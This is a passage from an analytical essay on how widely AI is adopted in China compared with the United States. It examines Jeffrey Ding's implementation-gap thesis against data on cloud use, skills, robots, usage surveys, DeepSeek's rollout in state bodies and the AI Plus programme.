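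## Evidence from technology and AI in use in China

Ding also cites data on technology in use, though much of it dates from 2021 or earlier.

### Cloud computing, software and skills

Ding's clearest comparison concerns cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and software over the internet instead of running their own machines. *China's AI Implementation Gap* put the average adoption rate among American firms in 2018 at over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate. Ding expects much of AI to reach firms through cloud services. The Chinese government has subsidised cloud computing, but he thinks its controls on information have worked against the subsidies. Censorship and rules on where companies may keep data make it hard for small businesses to use foreign services, and security concerns have made large state-owned companies hesitant to move their data to outside providers.

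Ding offers less evidence on industrial software. He told the Commission that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and digital factories, citing Chinese industry reports from 2019 and 2020. In the later essay he added that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun projects using data-based predictions to improve their work, for example in managing supplies. He gave no comparable American figure, so this is evidence of low adoption but not of a gap with the United States.

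The cloud gap probably persists. In 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, still described China's cloud adoption as relatively low in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, but gave no new percentage. The 2018 ratio may be well out of date.

To compare skills, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. He wanted a measure that accounted for quality, because raw counts of computer science graduates overstate China's strength. In 2020–21 China had 29 such universities and the United States had 159.

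The standard is very low and does not quite measure what it is meant to. A university could pass because of a single specialist who taught no undergraduates, while a good engineering school that concentrated on teaching would fail. A university with 50,000 students counts the same as a small college. Ding treats papers as a sign of innovation capacity, which makes them an odd test of skill infrastructure. He described a better standard in a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS: a developer who can take an open-source model, adapt it to an industry's data and show how a company could use it. The count of universities does not measure how many such developers either country has.

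Ding also cites an estimate that China has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and a Chinese ministry's report of a shortage of 5 million. However, a shortage can grow because firms want more AI, not only because universities train too few people. The count of universities also came too early to capture the effect of the new AI major. In a February 2021 survey of computer vision specialists and students in China, 7 percent had studied that major.

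### Trains, cars and factory robots

China has also deployed some technologies faster and on a larger scale than any other country. Ding accepts this for high-speed rail and mobile payments, but wrote for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that these cases "run counter to the overall trend". His reply is reasonable for both examples, because neither required thousands of firms to reorganise how they produce things. A state railway can build a network by central decision, and a shop needs little more than a phone to accept mobile payments.

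Electric vehicles are a harder case for Ding's argument. Hao Chen, a Harvard research fellow, explains in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* how China's political system can push a technology into use. The central government sets a goal, local governments compete to meet it, state investors fund firms that apply the technology, and large manufacturers become early customers. In electric vehicles and solar power, this led to rapid commercialisation and falling prices, followed by overcapacity. According to CSIS, total profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. Ding gives little weight to leadership in a single new industry, such as Japan's in consumer electronics, but the same process could help spread AI.

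Robots fit Ding's argument least well, because firms install them in production, which is what he means by diffusion. Chinese factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation in 2024, and American factories had 393,700. Ding named industrial robots as a Chinese weakness in his 2023 testimony and again in 2024.

China has 5.1 times as many robots as the United States, but its lead disappears when the count is adjusted for the size of its workforce. American manufacturers employ roughly 13 million people, so China is ahead per worker only if its manufacturing workforce is smaller than about 67 million. Common estimates are 100 million or more. At 100 million, China would have about 200 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, against about 300 in the United States. A workforce estimate that left out small private factories could put China ahead. Even 200 is impressive for a country where wages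 are much lower and firms have less reason to replace workers. Robot adoption is no longer a Chinese weakness, but the raw total does not show that Chinese industry is more automated than American industry.

In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disagrees outright with Ding about the past 20 years. He thinks China did a "pretty amazing job" of using diffusion to move into more valuable kinds of production. His example is the millions of restaurants, nail salons and drivers that joined platforms such as WeChat and Meituan to take orders and payments.

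Productivity figures partly support Ding's argument. Growth in China's total factor productivity fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after it, when online platforms were spreading fastest. But productivity growth also slowed in most other countries, and Ding attributes part of China's slowdown to wasteful spending on infrastructure, so slow diffusion may not be the main cause.

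### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of AI use differ on which country is ahead. CSIS compared three of them. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, reports two more recent figures, one from China's official internet survey and one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Survey | Group covered | What counted as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations | Organisation reports using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
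| McKinsey, March 2025 | Survey respondents in Greater China and North America | Regular use for work | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people | Any use of AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Official Chinese survey, December 2025 | Whole population | Generative AI in the past six months | 42.8% | – |
| St. Louis Fed, November 2025 | Working-age adults | Generative AI | – | 54.6% |

An organisation can truthfully report using generative AI if one team is trying it out, which helps explain why the SAS figures are so high. American organisations were slightly ahead on the stricter question of whether they had fully implemented the technology. McKinsey's totals appear to describe individuals. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents regularly used AI for work only and 31 percent used it both for work and privately, for a total of 56 percent. Microsoft's figures cover everyone of working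 age, including farmers and people without jobs, so they are bound to be lower than figures for businesses.

The official figure for China is nearly three times as high as Microsoft's. Microsoft estimates use by adjusting data on its own products for differences between countries, so it could easily miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The official survey counted 602 million users, up from about 249 million a year earlier, but it included anyone who had used a generative AI product even once in six months.

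China Innovation Watch's conclusion that China is behind is less certain than it looks, because it rests on the two newest figures, and the Chinese percentage includes children and pensioners while the American one does not. By Microsoft's numbers, China has about 977 million people of working age. If all 602 million users were in that group, its usage rate would be 62 percent. The true rate must be lower, and could be above or below the American 54.6 percent.

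China has more AI users than the United States. Even Microsoft's low estimate implies 150.4 million Chinese users, compared with 57.9 million Americans. A large number of users brings AI companies revenue and data to improve their products. But Ding's argument is about how thoroughly an economy uses technology, so the share of people who use AI matters more than the total.

Ding told UBS that he would disregard such surveys. If 90 percent of businesses in an industry report using AI, he said, the figure is probably more misleading than informative, because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. His own essay on the implementation gap does cite a survey, but for a point that his objection doesn't undermine. The survey found that in April 2024 only 7 percent of American respondents used ChatGPT every day, and that many people in the six countries covered had tried such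 tools just once or twice, so casual use was common outside China as well. None of the five surveys is an official count of firms that have built AI into their work, which would be the best test of his argument.

### DeepSeek in state bodies

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, cheap model in January 2025, many reports described its rapid adoption. The Financial Times described a nationwide push to install it everywhere from hospitals to local governments. A Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" it by early March.

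Ding answered these reports in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, which introduced his translation of an article by Erica Zhao for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Zhao reported that most state bodies that obtained DeepSeek did so by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server that comes with the model installed and runs on the buyer's premises. Ding attributes their popularity partly to a reluctance to pay for software alone, which he traces to widespread piracy in the 2000s.

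By the time Zhao wrote, the market had cooled. Sales inquiries had dropped since April from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Only one of the vendors Zhao asked reported a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. Ding calls the adoption shallow because many early buyers wanted to announce that they had DeepSeek and gave little thought to which version suited them or what software they would run on it. It was narrow because few customers followed the first wave. It was slow because testing a machine, connecting it to local data and training staff can take months, and vendors often advertised a project before doing that work. The machines could not always serve enough people at once in large hospitals, and small hospitals often had outdated computer systems.

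Both accounts can be true, since a city government may install a model that its staff seldom open. Zhao's reporting is good evidence that announcements overstated use, but it covers only one product over a few months. A buyer who already has a machine may not need another so soon. Other organisations may have used DeepSeek through a cloud service or downloaded it for free, and machine sales would not include them.

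### Why adoption might be slow

Several of the proposed explanations involve the state. The companies that sold the most all-in-one machines were established suppliers with good connections to state-owned firms and banks, and Zhao found that these relationships mattered more than anything else in winning sales. If buyers choose suppliers this way, better products from newer companies will spread less easily. The government can also order state-owned firms to adopt AI more easily than other companies, but Sheehan notes that state-owned firms are not known for technical talent or for adapting quickly.

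The evidence is mixed for a related explanation, that China's central government favors selected firms and so deprives others of money and customers. According to CSIS, Chinese industrial policy usually supports whole industries rather than single firms, and 80 percent of the competition for support takes place at the local level. The result is often too much competition. But support is unpredictable. About a third of industries receive it for only one year, which discourages investments that take longer to pay off.

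Skill shortages are the cause most closely tied to Ding's theory. He told the Commission that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of its output on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research. One explanation he mentions is that education takes longer to show results. The preference for research continues in the five-year plan running to 2030, under which research spending is to grow by at least 7 percent a year, according to Fortune (2026). A white paper by the Chinese technology company Baidu and Zhejiang University found that many universities lacked the computers and data to give AI students practical experience, a problem that new degree programmes alone will not fix.

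### AI Plus

China's government now shares Ding's view that adoption matters. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The programme's targets are for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030.

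These targets are a poor guide to diffusion in Ding's sense. The devices include smartphones, cars, home appliances and watches with AI features, so much of the progress could come simply from people replacing old phones. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney points out that the government has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese policy experts, whether the percentages applied to the six fields or to the whole economy, and got different answers. He thinks the targets are close to impossible to meet but also largely symbolic.

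In his view, such plans work by "call and response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials, companies and investors rush to act on it because they expect promotion or profit. Many of the projects are wasteful, but he thinks similar campaigns for the internet in 2015 and AI in 2017 made a real difference because so much money followed.

He doubts that AI Plus will repeat that success, mainly because less money is available. Government revenue fell from about 25 percent of output in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, as income from land sales fell sharply. Private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked at about $25 billion in 2021 and was $8.6 billion in 2024. By early September 2025 it had reached $5.7 billion for the year, compared with around $100 billion in the rest of the world. Investors also remember the government's crackdown on technology companies and are slower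 to follow its lead. Building AI into a factory's work is also much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app.

Sheehan also sets out the case that the plan will succeed. The richest cities, where most AI companies are based, have more money than the national average suggests. Chinese robot makers work close to the factories that would use their machines, so they can test and improve the machines quickly. The plan also gives officials political cover to experiment, and it may encourage courts to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work. Still, Sheehan leans towards thinking the plan will fail. He sees a decent chance that China will spread AI well over the next five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, but he would credit economic recovery, easier technology and determined entrepreneurs rather than the plan.

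Chen is more hopeful about government direction, particularly for robots. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, provides for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". Chen says the plan contains detailed targets for industries from shipbuilding to textiles. Several makers of humanoid robots have produced more than 1,000 units and won contracts with large manufacturers such as the carmaker BYD. But the robots' hands are still clumsy, and models trained on text are poor at judging distance and movement in a busy factory. Chen expects China to benefit fully from its advantages only if engineers solve these problems, which could take five to ten years.

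The evidence of results so far is mostly impressions. Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Fortune that people in China are eager to try AI in many settings, but Wang has AI products to sell. In August 2026, the economist Choyleva argued in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China was deploying AI widely while also pursuing the most advanced models. The official survey recorded a jump in users, but most of it came before AI Plus could have had much effect, and the users were people rather than firms.

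Ding had not changed his mind by 2026, when he told UBS that it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in spreading AI through its economy, and that the United States has a much larger margin for error. He cited China's low use of cloud computing, the many firms that still lack basic digital records, and weak demand from businesses, which are less willing than American ones to pay for AI subscriptions.

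However, low spending on subscriptions may not mean low use. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* that most Chinese AI companies publish their models for anyone to download and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. A Chinese firm could therefore use AI heavily and pay very little. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, though many of those developers work outside China. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, so cheap Chinese models are also helping American companies adopt AI.

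Ding would rather track job advertisements for AI engineers and the number of tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) that each industry uses. Both are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. But The Wire China notes that open models make adoption hard to measure, because users can download and adapt them. Token counts from AI providers would miss the use of models that firms run on their own machines, which may be a larger share of total use in China than in the United States.
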